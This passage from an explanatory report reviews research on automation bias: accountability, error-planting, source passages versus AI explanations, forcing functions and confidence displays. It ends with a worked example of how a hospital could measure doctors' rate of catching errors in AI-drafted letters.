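Holding people responsible for mistakes is one way to make them check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 participants in the flight simulation they used for their other student experiments. Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites this finding, and contrasts accountability with knowledge of AI, which doesn't reliably help. It describes a healthcare study in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on decision support more than novices or experts did. Even after 20 hours of AI training, the doctors in Qazi's trial did worse with flawed advice.

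A smaller experiment gives some support for accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. But people who expected to justify their strategy worked more slowly in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, an experiment in which 40 people managed resources with an AI agent.

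Accountability may help professionals less than it helps students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to airline pilots. Their study was small enough to miss a moderate effect, but pilots also already know that they are responsible for safety, whereas students in a simulation have little at stake until somebody asks them to explain themselves. Doctors are more like the pilots. NHS England already holds them accountable for the accuracy of AI-written notes, so reminding them will probably change little. An audit that showed each doctor which errors she had missed might help more.

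People also check more after they have seen a machine fail. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, everyone heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the test, 18% of this group overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. While the aid was reporting no problems, the group that had seen it fail opened about 19 readings a minute, roughly a third more than the other group's 14.

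When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (18% and 22%). The second group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the first group had learned in training. This kind of training may therefore prevent only the first mistake, which is still worthwhile if that mistake could kill a patient. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

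The lesson was also narrow, since seeing the aid miss faults didn't make people any better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Training doctors on letters with invented diagnoses might therefore not make them any better at noticing a missing allergy.

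An organisation can repeat the lesson by planting errors in everyday work. Airport security software does something similar, adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then showing screeners whether they found them. Planted errors make mistakes less rare and give people prompt feedback. If 1% of an AI tool's drafts are wrong, planting errors in another 2% would raise the share to about 3%. The method may work less well for prose, because mistakes in prose vary more than the shapes of guns and knives.

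### Showing the source or explaining the answer

Some of Bahner's participants opened every reading they needed and still followed the machine's wrong diagnosis. People like them need information that is easier to compare with the machine's output.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this. They asked 162 members of the US public to judge answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants knew that the answers came from an AI. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance.

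| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

Participants who read explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the errors. The researchers excluded people who usually didn't open the supporting material, so skipping it can't explain much of the difference. In terms of the earlier formula, the explanations mainly lowered *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error.

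The comparison was rather unfair to explanations, though. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. Participants who believed the explanations thought they came from an independent check, and had no article to compare them with. The experiment is therefore good evidence about tools that defend their own answers, but weaker evidence about a second model that looks for mistakes.

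Participants who saw explanations also trusted the AI behind the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article). But they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the passages. A company that asked its staff whether they trusted the explanations would probably have missed the problem.

The type of support made little difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A doctor checking a single dose may need only the relevant line of the chart, but one checking a summary of a long hospital stay may need the whole record.

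Explanations and citations can sway doctors too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations containing a fair number of errors still made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer were much more likely to abandon their own right one. But when CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors also switched to the right answer more often if they thought a citation supported it (93 of 121 cases, compared with 17 of 50 if they didn't).

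The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged at least one citation supportive, and on 66% of the others. Hiding the citations would therefore have removed useful evidence. It would be better to help doctors tell whether a passage establishes the answer or only mentions the same disease.

### When explanations help

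Explanations can help people catch errors if they make the answer easier to check than to work out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition.

Finding the way out of a large maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Similarly, a doctor can quickly check a dose if the software shows the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication. An explanation of why a patient probably has lupus is harder to check, because the doctor has to consider what else could cause the symptoms and what the explanation has left out, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself.

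An explanation that is quick to read can still be hard to verify. Irons's participants read the explanations quickly, but they couldn't see the article containing the text that could have refuted them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help only if users also have meaningful incentives to scrutinise the output, and that tight deadlines and productivity targets at work encourage routine acceptance.

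Software can also highlight the claims it rates as least certain. But readers may then stop checking everything else, as radiologists seem to have done with images that software left unmarked. Suppose a reader catches 40% of errors in plain text, but with highlighting catches 80% of the highlighted errors and 10% of the rest. She will catch more overall only if the software highlights more than about 43% of the errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that reliable measures of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems, so a hospital should test what share of errors the software highlights before turning the feature on.

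### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who notice a conflict may find it easier to act on it if they have already committed to their own answer. Requiring them to answer first is an example of what designers call a forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept the machine's output. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision.

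The direct evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians consulted an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. But average accuracy doesn't show whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps clinicians catch errors, because they might reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

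The doctors in Chanda's study all decided before seeing CORA's advice, and their results show a drawback of this order. In 171 cases, CORA was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, and in 61 of them the doctor kept the wrong answer. Some would probably have rejected CORA's advice even if they had seen it first, but the experiment had no group that saw it first to compare them with.

Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also reports on a study in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. They may need the help most, but they can still fill a compulsory box with the first thing that comes to mind.

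The question people are asked may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI showed its plan along with a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

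Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it did not make the task more mentally demanding. Asking about hypothetical changes as well was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. This might be because people can compare an assumption with the original request, whereas a hypothetical change may lead them away from the text they are supposed to check. Participants thought the question about changes was more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its staff would have picked the less effective one.

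If weighing the AI's advice takes too much effort, people may stop using it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a study of three radiology departments by Lebovitz and colleagues. In two of them, radiologists found the AI's input so hard to reconcile with their own judgement that they ignored it. Ignoring the advice protects patients from the AI's errors but also removes any benefit. To reduce the number of recommendations people have to evaluate, the AI could withhold its advice in some cases. If it does so where it is least reliable, people will handle those cases only as well as they would without the AI.

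### Confidence in each case

A pilot who knows that a machine is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether its current answer is right. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed the type of icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence.

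The pilots who saw the updates stalled significantly less often. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which automation bias makes difficult. A drop in the machine's confidence gives pilots a reason to doubt the machine rather than their own flying.

A confidence value helps only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. Showing 95% confidence next to a wrong answer will make people more likely to accept it. The values therefore need testing against known outcomes, for instance by checking that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. In the trial with 72 doctors, the warning lights came with information about ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the case-by-case warnings.

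### Stating a conclusion or organising evidence

Irons and colleagues think their passages worked better than their explanations because they only provided information, while the explanations also recommended a verdict. This fits the diversion study, in which continuous information helped pilots consider factors the system didn't cover. The two icing experiments gave conflicting results on whether wrong advice does more harm when it tells pilots what to do.

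Another difference is that the passages quoted the article, while a language model wrote the explanations and could misstate the facts. A fairer test of the theory would give one group a neutral summary of the evidence and another group a summary with a verdict, both written by the same model.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows users a summary of the evidence before the AI's answer. Before building it, the researchers watched five people use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it, and saw signs that people anchored on the answer and trusted the tables too much. Six people with experience in food science then tried the new tool. They inspected the evidence before seeing the answer, and traced some discrepancies back to the step where the software had gone wrong. The study shows how people can use such a tool, but it was small and had no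 comparison group, so it doesn't measure how many more errors they catch.

An AI that only organises evidence can still mislead people by leaving something out. Lee and colleagues point out that users cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Evidence without a verdict may also make people too cautious. Irons's participants rejected 16% of correct answers when they had only passages, perhaps because they assumed an answer was wrong if three paragraphs did not support it.

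### When a remedy causes more errors than it prevents

The harm from rejecting more right outputs can outweigh the benefit of catching more wrong ones. Suppose a remedy raises the catch rate from 30% to 50%, but also raises the share of right outputs that people reject from 1% to 2%. The residual-error formula gives the results for 10,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
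|---|---|---|
| 2% | 238 | 296 |
| 5% | 445 | 440 |
| 10% | 790 | 680 |

The remedy lowers the total only if more than about 4.8% of outputs are wrong. In general, if *c* is the rise in the catch rate and *r* is the rise in wrongful rejections, both in percentage points, a remedy reduces total error when:

share of outputs that are wrong > *r* ÷ (*r* + *c*)

Here that is 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or 4.8%. A remedy that works well today could therefore do harm after the AI's next upgrade, even if people use it the same way.

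The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a wrong output is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 1%. If the remedy adds 30 seconds to every review, checking 10,000 outputs takes an extra 83 hours. The remedy prevents 110 wrong decisions when 10% of outputs are wrong but only five when 5% are, so preventing each wrong decision takes about 45 minutes of extra review in the first case and nearly 17 hours in the second.

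In Irons's results, the full article raised the catch rate by 33 percentage points and the wrongful rejection rate by seven, compared with explanations. By the same formula, if those rates stayed the same, people with the article would make fewer total errors than people with explanations only when the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, people with the article would misjudge about 10% of its answers, and people with explanations a little under 5%. Accepting every answer unread would give an error rate of 5%, so the explanations would add almost nothing.

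The rates would probably change, because people would learn that a better AI was usually right and reject fewer of its answers. Someone who rejects a right answer may also look it up again, which takes a few minutes but doesn't lead to a wrong decision. Both points favour showing people the source.

### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting errors and counting how many its staff correct. A hospital could take AI-drafted letters it knows to be accurate, change one fact in each, and put them in the doctors' normal queue. The software would have to hold these letters back after a doctor signs them, so that none reaches a patient.

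Planting the errors in the finished text is best. Lee and colleagues instead disrupted several steps inside their system, for example by reversing whether a chemical made a disease more or less likely. Because the system generated its answers live, they could not control how many visible errors each participant encountered. Irons and colleagues prepared wrong answers in advance and edited them to match the right ones in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by style alone.

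The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because errors in randomly chosen letters may be much easier to catch. The hospital could reuse mistakes the tool has made. But it knows only about the ones somebody noticed, so even this test will probably somewhat overstate how well the doctors catch errors.

About 100 planted errors are enough for a rough estimate. If doctors catch half of them, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes nearly 400 errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, the hospital needs about 95 errors before the change and 95 after. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, it needs about 360 before and 360 after.

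These numbers hold only if each error is an independent test, but one doctor's results are correlated because careful doctors catch more errors than careless ones. The formula for the effective number of sources applies here too. If 12 doctors each receive eight planted errors and the correlation between one doctor's results is 0.2, the 96 errors provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones. Giving two errors each to 48 doctors would provide as much as 80.

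A test can greatly overstate the catch rate if doctors know about it. Suppose doctors normally check 40% of letters against the chart and correct 60% of the errors in those letters, for a catch rate of 24%. If they hear about the test and start checking 80% of letters, the measured catch rate will rise to 48%, then fall again when the test ends. The hospital can look for this by comparing how long doctors spend on each letter before and during the test.

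Doctors may learn from the test even if they haven't heard about it. In Bahner's experiment, people in the warned group were much less likely to overlook a fault after they had missed one, and Reichenbach and colleagues found a similar effect for wrong diagnoses. How a doctor handles her first planted error is therefore the best guide to how she normally works, and the hospital should report those first results separately.

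Planting errors too often also inflates the measured rate, because people find more errors when errors are common. Planting one error in every 200 letters disturbs normal work much less than planting one in 20, but the hospital then needs 20,000 letters to test 100 errors instead of 2,000. Alternatively, the hospital could tell everyone that it plants errors all year round. Any extra vigilance would then be part of how doctors normally work, and the measured rate would be realistic for as long as the programme continued.

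To measure how often doctors change correct text to wrong text, the hospital has to compare signed letters with the original drafts and the patients' records, because planted errors can't measure this. Detecting a rise in these changes from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 correct drafts before the remedy and as many after it, compared with about 95 planted errors for the rise in the catch rate. A hospital that ran only the planted-error test could easily adopt a remedy that increased its total number of errors.
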